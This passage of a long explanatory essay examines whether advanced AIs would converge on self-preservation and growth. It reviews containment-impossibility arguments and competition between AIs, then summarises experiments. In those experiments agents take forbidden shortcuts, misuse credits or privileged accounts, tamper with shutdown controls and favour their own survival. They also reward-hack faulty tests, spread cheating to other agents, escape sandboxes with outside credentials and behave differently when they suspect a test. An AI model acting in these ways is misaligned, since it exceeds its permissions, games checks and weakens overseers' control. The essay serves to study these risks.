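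However, Keeper doesn't need to judge every possible program. It can use a checker that answers "safe" or "not sure", and run only the programs marked "safe". For example, a purchasing program might read a request, reduce any order above 100 chips to 100, send the order and stop. It has no loops, and it is easy to confirm that it never orders more than 100 chips at a time. Programmers can also verify much larger systems if they design them for verification. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, which Ellen doubts.

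But Keeper would have to reject many harmless programs that it couldn't verify. Ellen argues that an AI restricted to predictable functions might adapt so poorly that it would never become fully autonomous. Keeper might compromise by letting an unverified planner make proposals and having a small verified program enforce limits on them. This would work well for a limit such as 100 chips, but would do much less to guarantee that an order was good for books, because nobody knows how to state that as a property a checker could prove.

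Several papers use results like Rice's to argue that people can't control a superintelligence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021) assumes that such a system will contain a program that can run every other program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program, which is infeasible. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control, defined as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable.

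These are very high standards. The designers of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, since otherwise they could play as well as it does, but they can predict that it will beat them. Keeper would similarly have to preserve its concern for books without knowing everything its parts would do.

Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* argues that safety tests can never reliably show what an AI would do once it had power over humanity. No test carried out before then could distinguish an AI that tells people the truth from one that tells the truth until it gains that power and then lies. This is correct if behaviour in tests is the only evidence. Keeper could also examine how a part works and how its factories produced it, though with a large neural network this might not be enough to tell the two apart.

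Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that advanced AI is uncontrollable, quotes a warning that claims of impossibility cover every approach anyone will ever think of. Such a claim is hard to prove about a machine nobody has designed. Ellen would also accept less than certainty, namely a sound guarantee that the chance of the AI causing human extinction over about 500 years is below some acceptably low limit.

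None of these theorems rules out such a ceiling. If Keeper had a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its goal each year, the chance over 500 years would be about 0.5 per cent. Over a million years it would be more than 99.99 per cent, so any goal would eventually be lost if the risk stayed constant. But if the risk were 1 in 1,000 in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would stay below 1 in 500 for ever. Whether Keeper could keep reducing the risk like this depends on engineering, which the theorems don't cover.

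### The exchange with Sandberg

Landry and Ellen have tried to produce a more relevant theorem with Sandberg's help. Remmelt Ellen's *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024) describes five conversations between Landry and Sandberg, which began with an exploratory exchange on a conference panel and moved on to the control theory of advanced AI. In the fourth, the two set out how a control system, an AI and the human environment affect one another, and in the fifth they arrived at a simple model. According to Ellen, it took eight hours to explain the idea clearly to Sandberg.

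The model is named after hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit alters about half of the output, and the only known way to predict the result is to run the function. A program that passes its input through unchanged is at the other extreme. Most programs fall in between, and their "hashiness" is how much they mix information. Sandberg proposed studying families of simple functions that vary in complexity and hashiness. Some would represent the AI and others the system that keeps it aligned, to find out when the alignment system can keep the AI producing a desired output.

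According to Sandberg, the underlying thesis is that no mechanism can guarantee aligned behaviour, because the resources needed become unattainable as the desired behaviour gets more complex and abstract. This is weaker than Petillo's version of step five, since it allows that simpler goals might be guaranteed. For instance, Keeper might be able to guarantee that a certain text survived, but not that human culture flourished.

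The model would also have to resemble a real AI. Ellen argues that a fully autonomous AI must be fairly hashy, because it has to respond differently to different circumstances. But a response can depend on circumstances in a regular way, as when a cooling system works harder on hot days. A purchasing program that placed a completely different order after every small change in demand would be useless to Keeper, so Keeper would have good reason to choose parts that were easier to predict.

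No proof of step five appears to have been published. In 2024 Ellen acknowledged that nobody had written a theorem in mathematical notation proving uncontainability from empirically sound premises. Landry had set out the reasoning in computer programs and precise analytical language, which Ellen conceded other researchers could not readily follow. When a commenter on Petillo's summary asked for a link to the proof, Ellen asked in reply whether people would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar language, and said they first had to understand the argument's overall shape.

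The project's goal was to draft at least one paper by the following April. The page for HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, which Ellen helped to organise, lists a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming. Even a successful proof of uncontainability would show only that some harmful effects must escape control. It would not show that those effects would converge on the extinction of organic life, a claim that Ellen's plan leaves for later work.

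## Would competition between AIs make them all behave alike?

Even if Keeper kept all its parts working for books, it might have to share the solar system with other AIs, and it couldn't scrap a rival the way it scraps a faulty purchasing program. Suppose some AIs put all their resources into growth, while others spent some on books or gardens. After long enough, the AIs that only grew might own nearly all the machinery in existence. Most AIs would then behave alike, even though none had changed its goal.

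*The Future of Human Evolution*, a 2004 essay by Bostrom, describes this danger. Bostrom imagines a population of digital minds in which some spend part of their time on things people value, such as play and art, and others spend all of it on work that pays for more copies of themselves. The playful minds become an ever smaller share of the population. Minds might also replace parts of their own thinking with cheaper specialised programs, until the economy was full of intelligent activity but nobody in it was conscious. Bostrom concludes that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy, perhaps a heavy tax on growth, to change which traits helped a mind to spread.

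### From competition to selfish traits

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to the companies and armed forces that use AI. He presents it as a speculative story, which goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and armed forces hand work to AIs because AIs do it more cheaply and reliably than people. Those that refuse fall behind.
2. After months without having to correct anything, people stop checking. A company whose AI has run good advertising campaigns from detailed instructions simply tells it to run another, and may give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire.
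3. Users set different limits. A careful company tells its AI not to break the law, and a careless one tells it not to get caught.
4. The AI with looser limits has all the other's options and some extra ones, so it does better whenever an extra one pays. Competitors copy it.
5. Deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding shutdown also help an AI to succeed, so AIs that do these things spread too.
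6. AIs design their successors, perhaps many generations in a few minutes. The designs that programmers constrain least improve fastest and move furthest from what anyone intended.

Hendrycks calls the resulting AIs selfish, but they need not have selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, counts any trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps engineers build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand, even if the engineers asked it to.

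Hendrycks expects that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He also tells an optimistic story, which ends well largely because there is no competition. In it, one trustworthy laboratory sells its AI to the whole world at a reasonable price, and nobody has much reason to build another.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would favour selfish AIs while people do the choosing, and they compare the process to domestication. Farmers compete with one another but still breed docile cattle, because a farmer doesn't want a bull that attacks him. A company likewise has good reason to avoid an AI that might empty its bank account. But buyers can select only for the docility they can observe, and a company might be happy with an AI that obeyed its owner and cheated everyone else. The comparison also fails once AIs do the breeding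 themselves, as fully autonomous ones could, so domestication is a better guide to the AIs people would start with than to their distant successors.

Step 4 depends on what happens to an AI that breaks the rules. Suppose breaking a law earns $1 million, but one time in ten the AI is caught, loses the profit and pays a fine. If the fine is $5 million, the AI still gains $400,000 on average. If the fine is $20 million, it loses $1.1 million on average, so an AI that calculates its expected profit will obey the law. Other AIs might also refuse to deal with a known cheat. Competition can therefore reward honesty, as long as someone strong enough enforces the rules. This is less reassuring for people if AIs benefit only from being honest with each other. Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms that make humans cooperate might fail between AIs and humans.

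Competition doesn't always favour a single type, either. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate, and blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, so no colour wins permanently. AIs might also settle into many ways of surviving, as animals and plants have. They would then be alike mainly in being good at surviving and spreading, and they could still lose any concern for people that got in the way of that.

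### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI was hostile and no single advance was dramatic. Economies and states depend on people, which is part of why they serve them. A government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax and robots staffed the army, that reason would be much weaker. A government that then spent less on its citizens and more on computing might also gain power relative to its neighbours.

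Here selection acts on institutions, and it could make them behave alike even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it to. If ministries that neglect people outcompete those that don't, more obedient AIs would only help ministries neglect people more efficiently.

Paul Christiano was less worried about institutions in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He argued that a company of 10,000 people may be much more capable than any one of them, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends, and when it does something antisocial, it is usually because influential people want the money. He therefore thought institutions were considerably weaker than humans and would probably remain so over the medium term. This argument fits companies that need employees, but a company staffed by AIs would pay few wages. Its remaining link to people would be its shareholders, who might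 let AIs manage their shares.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for combining gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted technical progress, a combination that isn't guaranteed. As long as chip plants need human engineers and suppliers, a state that neglected those people would slow its own AI industry. This gives people some bargaining power, but only until machines can do the remaining jobs, so it would not protect them from a fully autonomous AI.

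### What a small disadvantage costs

The argument from competition assumes that even a slight concern for something other than growth is eventually fatal. Suppose Keeper has a rival called Sprawl, which wants only to expand as fast as it can. They start out the same size. Sprawl reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. Keeper spends a hundredth of its gains on books and grows by 9.9 per cent. If growth compounds continuously, then after t years the ratio of Sprawl's size to Keeper's is

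e^((0.100 − 0.099) × t)

| Years | Sprawl's size divided by Keeper's | Keeper's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 48 per cent |
| 500 | 1.6 | 38 per cent |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 27 per cent |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.005 per cent |

Sprawl's apparent victory in the last row is physically impossible. Growing by 10 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply its size by a number with 435 digits, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

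A limit on resources can stop Keeper and Sprawl from growing while Keeper still has a large share. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. If each began with half of the 20 trillion watts that people use now, together they would be using all the Sun's output after about 307 years, and Keeper would have 42 per cent of it. Unless Sprawl could then take that share by force, Keeper's fondness for books would have reduced its share only from half to 42 per cent.

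Keeper could avoid even this loss by printing nothing for 307 years. It would grow as fast as Sprawl during that time and end up with half the Sun's output. It could then spend all of that output on books, which would give it about 18 per cent more energy for them than if it had printed some along the way. Competition would therefore make the two machines behave alike for those three centuries without changing either one's goals.

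The same strategy could work between the stars. A probe able to build an industry at its destination would have to carry a huge amount of data on engineering and navigation. An instruction to make books later might add a billionth to that data and, since data is only a small part of the probe's mass, slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. After a journey of 10 billion light years, Keeper's probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind Sprawl's, or less than four days. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race would end with the two almost level, before the delay could grow large enough to matter. Accidents, such as hitting a stray rock, would matter far more.

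Waiting requires self-control, because Keeper would spend centuries rewarding its parts for growth, and that is when selection among them would be most likely to weaken its concern for books. It would need some way to check, before the race ended, that it still intended to print them.

Some values can't be postponed: Keeper can wait 300 years to print a novel, but an AI that cares about people alive now has to keep them alive throughout. That would take the largest share of its resources at the start, when all the industry was on Earth and people and machines needed the same land and electricity. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI whose industry later spanned the solar system could leave the planet alone and give up very little. On these figures, competition would threaten concern for people most in the first decades or centuries.

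A binding agreement is another way to close the gap. Suppose Keeper's rival wanted paperclips instead of growth. Both would like to start producing, but neither would want to fall behind. If each agreed to spend a hundredth of its gains on production, both would grow at 9.9 per cent and stay level. Likewise, if fear of the other led each to spend 30 per cent of its resources on arms, a treaty that cut this to 5 per cent would leave each with 36 per cent more for everything else, without changing the balance between them.

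Sprawl would have no reason to accept a limit on growth, because growth is all it wants. Keeper might still persuade it not to fight, since a war would slow Sprawl's expansion. But the race to grow wouldn't be stopped by the usual remedy for wasteful competition, finding an arrangement that both sides prefer.

### Copying a rival's strategy

When Keeper delays its spending, it uses Sprawl's strategy for its own purposes. Christiano generalizes this into the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that they can decide later how to use it, which is useful because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

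The assumption supports an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AIs control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs and each as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, every group would end up with as much influence as the AIs, so people together would keep 99 per cent.

Copying is easiest when the strategy is to gather resources. An aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one, with the profits going into a different account. It is harder when a strategy depends on numbers. A group that trades only with those who share its values does better the more of them there are, so a majority can copy a minority but not the other way round. Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. These seem to bear most directly on competition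 between AIs:

| What could prevent copying | Example | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed alignment | People can build very capable AIs but can't choose their goals | Probably the most important failure |
| Human fragility | A rival threatens to release a plague that harms people but not machines | A real asymmetry, though machines also depend on fragile infrastructure |
| Unequal persuasion | A simple ideology wins converts more easily than a subtle one | More important than fragility, because it matters sooner |
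| Threats | A group with 1 per cent of resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half | No firm view, but possibly a big problem |
| Recklessness | A rival uses a productive technology that might destroy the world | Probably not a big problem |
| Easier cooperation | AIs with explicit goals merge them, while 99 human groups are still negotiating | Probably manageable |
| Other preferences | People spend most of their resources on the present | A one-time advantage for the AIs |

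The last failure could do a lot of harm even if it happened only once. If the AIs held 1 per cent of resources and devoted all of it to the long-term future, while people devoted a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AIs' 1 per cent would compete with 9.9 per cent. The AIs could then end up with about 9 per cent of the influence.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argued that accepting human control could also make an AI less competitive. People make mistakes about what they want and how to get it. A corrigible AI, one that lets its overseers correct it, modify it or shut it down, might have to go along with those mistakes, while an unaligned rival exploited them. The corrigible AI might also find a winning plan that its overseers couldn't understand well enough to approve. Christiano replied that the AI wouldn't be limited to plans its user could think of. A user could want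 it to gain resources and leave the user in control of them, and the AI could work out how. This reply is a better answer to the objection about clever plans than to the one about delay. If Keeper had to wait a day for a person to approve each move and Sprawl didn't, Keeper would be slower even if it copied Sprawl's plan.

Rohin Shah thought that people would probably keep 99 per cent of the resources if they had solved alignment, started with that share and didn't fight among themselves. But he was unsure how they would get into that position. He usually worried about cases in which people failed to solve alignment and deployed the AIs anyway. The unaligned AIs might then hold most of the resources from the start.

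Even an aligned AI with plenty of resources might refuse to copy a strategy that worked. Suppose Sprawl could reach the next star 1 per cent sooner by burning up everything of use around the present one. Keeper could do the same, but it would have nothing left there to make books from. If it did this at every star, it could win the race but would never make the books that were its reason for competing. An AI that refused to lie or to cause suffering would be at a similar disadvantage wherever lying or cruelty helped an AI compete. How large these disadvantages would be depends on facts about technology and war that nobody knows yet, so we can't use the strategy-stealing assumption to settle whether good values would survive unlimited competition.

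It is also unclear how common AIs like Sprawl would be. People have little reason to build one on purpose. But an AI that began by valuing growth as a means might gain a slight advantage by coming to value it for its own sake, since it would never be tempted to stop. If such shifts happened many times, they could produce the convergence that Land predicts.

### What could end the competition

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that history's constant upheaval may be ending. Civilisation could settle into one state, as a roulette ball settles into one slot after an unpredictable spin. He isn't confident about when this would happen, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

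A single country, company or alliance could become so powerful that it has no serious rivals. MacAskill thinks this is reasonably likely if AIs that improve AI research make capabilities grow faster than exponentially. With ordinary exponential growth, a country a year behind stays behind by the same ratio. Suppose instead that a country's capability equals 1 divided by the number of years left until some final date, and that its rival's date is a year later. Two years before the leader's date, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as its rival. About five weeks before, it is 11 times as capable. No real system could follow this curve all the way, but a small lead could become decisive long before growth fell below the curve.

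The winner could start without a plan for all 500 years. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years, but use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. If the periods kept doubling, the first six would cover 630 years. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

Rivals might also stop competing by treaty. Two countries could agree to build all their military and police AIs to uphold the treaty, including by stopping anyone from building AIs that wouldn't. Each side would need to inspect the other's AIs and understand their goals. MacAskill thinks that progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, could make this possible in principle. The treaty would last only as long as the AIs enforcing it kept their goals, which depends on the kind of error correction discussed in the previous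 section.

Competition could fade without an agreement if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill suggests that the distances between stars might give defenders a permanent advantage. Whoever first settled a star system could then keep it, whether or not they were good at growing. If conquest became impossible when Keeper had 42 per cent of the resources, it could keep that share. But a permanent advantage for defenders is a guess, because it depends on weapons that don't exist.

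In each case, the values that last are those of whoever holds power when competition ends, and they may not be good. MacAskill warns that people who seize global power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator could avoid ever hearing a moral argument against the regime. Without foreign rivals, the regime would also face no outside punishment for its mistakes.

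An AI like Sprawl would never agree to limit its own growth, so the safest time to stop it is before anyone builds it. That could require closely supervising everyone with enough computing power to build one, but a government that could do this could also suppress its opponents. Forethought published more work on these problems in January 2026, including papers on world government and on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion.

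A single world power would also have trouble staying unified once it spread to other stars. An outpost 100 light years away would wait 200 years for the answer to a question, so it would have to enforce the rules on itself. If a few distant outposts came to prefer growth and their neighbours couldn't stop them, competition would begin again.

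## What do today's AI agents show?

Today's AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. They are a long way from Keeper and Burner, because people choose their tasks, supply their electricity and switch them off afterwards. But experiments can show whether these agents adopt the usual means to their goals, what happens to those goals during a long task, and whether behaviour that succeeds tends to spread.

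### Do agents adopt the usual means?

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, an early test of instrumental convergence in language models. Its 76 tasks give a model chances to evade shutdown, copy itself, break into computers, deceive people, hide unwanted behaviour or pretend to be aligned. Another model then judges whether the answer contains such reasoning.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of its training. Most of the stages came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Before the reinforcement learning, training on preferred answers had raised the share of answers with instrumental reasoning from 25 to 38 per cent. The share peaked at 46 per cent early in the reinforcement learning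 and fell to 12 per cent by the end. This fall suggests that reinforcement learning does not always push models towards convergent means.

The evidence is thin, though. The peak was 35 tasks out of 76 and the final figure was nine, and two judging models agreed on only 69 per cent of the answers on average. Alparslan and colleagues also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), which could have hidden some reasoning if later versions took longer to reach a conclusion. Owning more computers doesn't help solve a set maths problem, so this training did little to encourage the model to seek them. Training an AI to run a business for a year might have a different effect.

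*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what agents do as well as what they write. The study gave ten models seven jobs on simulated office systems. In one job, the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down as its budget runs out. It is allowed to scale the service back or request an extension, but it can also take a shortcut by using another team's credits without approval. Shortcuts in other jobs include tampering with shutdown controls and using a more privileged account. Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent.

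| Condition (210 runs each) | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 1.9 per cent |
| The same, but the job is critical | 1.9 per cent |
| The rules are vague | 6.7 per cent |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 8.1 per cent |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help with the job | 0.5 per cent |
| The rules forbid the shortcut and the official route doesn't work | 17.6 per cent |

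The agents hardly ever took a shortcut when the rules permitted it but it was useless. This is fairly direct evidence that they took shortcuts as a means to an end, as the argument from reasoning predicts. But that end was their current task. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed from the agents' records, the agent had tried the official route first, and nothing suggested a coherent plan against the user. Anthropic reports something similar from its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models. Unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, and in those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue "any independent goal".

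The models also reacted very differently to the same obstacle. When the official route failed and left the budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Two Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17 per cent of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs each. But a model with a true shortcut rate of nearly 2 per cent could also have taken none in 168 runs. That rate would matter a great deal in a machine that made such choices every day for centuries.

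Several groups have reported that models resist shutdown in adversarial tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this to goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that ambiguous instructions may explain much of the resistance.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for self-preservation indirectly. They gave each model test scores for an old system and a slightly better new one, and asked whether to make the change. Each model answered once after being told it was the old system and once after being told it was the new one, with the same scores. Across 1,000 such scenarios, the rate at which models recommended whichever system they had been told they were ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7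 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Thirteen of the models scored above 40 per cent.

However, the models were only assigned the roles of the old and new systems, so a model that argues for one and then the other may just be playing its part. Longer reasoning also weakened the bias. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 70 to 38 per cent. If the bias came from working out how to survive, we would expect longer reasoning to strengthen it.

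### Do goals last through a long task?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. For example, an agent might have to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while receiving news stories and emails that encouraged it to make more money. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without this pressure and 60 per cent with it would have a drift score of 0.2. The researchers tested four models and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

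When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents under pressure to make money had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Agents told to make money but pressured to reduce emissions had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Firmer instructions reduced the drift in both cases. So the agents were moving towards whatever their surroundings favoured, not towards one shared goal. They drifted more when the pressure was away from profit than when it was towards it, although money is a standard example of a convergent means.

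Newer models do better on this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A long-running AI would face this situation constantly, because each of its components would work from records left by earlier ones.

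Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents start to pursue a temporary sub-goal for its own sake. They told agents to reduce emissions for a while as a step towards making money, and then to switch to profit. In the hardest version, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 quarters on emissions and another 10 in which it should have been pursuing profit, and then new models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift from the profit goal within the next 10 quarters. The others mostly put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the green ones. This looks more like an incomplete switch than a new attachment to the environment, but drift was greater after 32 quarters of the temporary goal than after 16.

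In another experiment, the researchers rewrote an agent's goal halfway through, and the GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. This doesn't necessarily count against the argument for goal preservation, because the agents had no chance to prevent the rewrite. Their underlying goal may also have been to follow whatever instructions they currently had, in which case they lost nothing by dropping the old ones. Keeper's concern for books, by contrast, is supposed to be part of Keeper itself rather than a line of text that someone can edit.

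### Agents that change themselves

The argument that selection among an AI's parts could replace its goals applies only to AIs that change as they run. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that retrain themselves, keep notes or write their own tools. One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies from its past attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With access to the notes, and no change to the underlying model, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

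Models that trained on problems they wrote themselves also became less safe. Shao and colleagues tested two of them every 10 training steps for 200 steps, and their safety declined gradually throughout. A computer-using agent stopped treating phishing websites with caution after it trained on its own failures.

Some of this resembles selection, in that an agent tries various things, records what scored well, and does more of it. A customer-service agent whose refunds earn good ratings may start offering refunds nobody asked for. To test this, the researchers wrote such records by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models repeated what had scored well even though it now harmed the user or the business. For example, a medical agent recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

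These results support the earlier point that a concern can weaken if nothing rewards it. An agent that gets credit only for solving software problems has no particular reason to keep notes about when to refuse. But the agents didn't become more interested in their own survival or growth, which substrate-needs convergence requires. The experiments also didn't test how well a determined Keeper could correct itself, because nobody removed harmful notes as they built up.

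### Cheating that spreads

A behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

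Agents based on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' work. If the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one without a planted cheat, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

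Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the next round and 30 per cent did so three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the other agents.

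Correction worked only in certain forms. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat. The reviewer labelled the cheats but left them where other agents could learn from them, whereas in the earlier model of spread and removal, a variant that Keeper catches makes no more copies. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But warnings were much weaker once a cheat had been accepted, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

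The habit didn't last well, either. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figure was 39 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Today's agents usually start afresh with each conversation, which gives them some protection that an AI training on its own accepted work for centuries would lack.

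According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, unwanted behaviour also seems to have spread between agents in the July 2026 break-in that the AI evaluator METR investigated in August, though perhaps mainly among agents already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid's experiments show that a behaviour can spread through a population of AIs even when their instructions forbid it and none of them plans the spread. They are weaker evidence for the kind of selection Landry and Ellen describe, because the agents didn't reproduce, their underlying models never changed, and honest work was bound to fail the faulty test. The behaviour that spread was a way of passing that test, and it did nothing to maintain or expand the hardware.

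### Training makes a large difference

In Vaid's experiments, models with different training behaved differently in the same situation, which is not what we would expect if alignment history made no difference. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain why the models behaved differently, although a separate study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

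Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and the later Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain an agent's actions. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But newer models don't always behave better. On Migliarini and colleagues' test of self-preservation, GPT-5.1 scored 20 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 61 per cent.

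Small details of training can have wide effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved on unrelated ones. A critical blog post, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), quotes what appears to be Anthropic's explanation. According to that explanation, the models had learned from their training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and adding one line that told them cheating was acceptable in this case removed the association.

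Differences between models also persisted in what seem to be some of the longest tests so far, in which the company Emergence AI ran simulated worlds for weeks. The only account here is a short news summary, Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026). Agents based on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 simulated crimes in 15 days, and worlds run by Grok 4.1 Fast collapsed into violence within four days. GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected the tasks they needed to survive, and many died. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but used coercion when they shared a world with other models.

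This is some evidence against quick convergence, since the same world led to very different societies. But the change in the Claude agents suggests that competition or imitation can override differences in training. A few weeks is too short a time to tell which influence would be stronger over centuries.

### Other explanations for the results

Prompts can suggest the behaviour that researchers are looking for. Alparslan and colleagues counted 41 of InstrumentalEval's 76 tasks that use openly harmful language, but found that this and two other features of the wording explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Unclear rules can have a similar effect. In a follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route didn't work. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18.

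Models' training text also includes a great deal about AI. The Anthropic passage in the blog post reports signs that earlier alignment papers had influenced some of the model's behaviour. A model that resists shutdown might therefore be copying behaviour described in its training text instead of reasoning that survival would help it. This is a particular problem for evidence of convergence, because most large models have learned from much the same text and may behave alike for that reason, without having reached the same conclusion independently.

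A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they couldn't detect suspicion that a model didn't express. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges the limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. This makes the improvement in the sandbox tests harder to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Some of the fall from 39 per cent could be due to the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and the published figures don't show how much.

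### What nobody has tested

None of these agents maintains its own hardware. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch, but design is a small part of maintaining hardware, which also requires running mines, chip plants and power stations. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate even AI research, but was uncertain. Experiments therefore can't yet show whether faults in robot arms would spread through factories or whether growth-favouring hardware would escape correction.

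People still decide which models to copy, retrain or withdraw, so the results so far come from AIs under a selection pressure that fully autonomous AIs would not face.

Researchers could test convergence more directly with software alone. They could give large groups of agents opposite goals, as Arike and colleagues did on a small scale, and let the agents rewrite their own notes, tools and training for months. The researchers could then measure whether the groups were becoming more alike in their means, in their goals, or in neither. Some groups could have backup copies, independent inspections and regular restarts, and others none. If goals converged only in the groups without these protections, that would be evidence that error correction works. If they converged in every group, step five of the substrate-needs argument would look much stronger.

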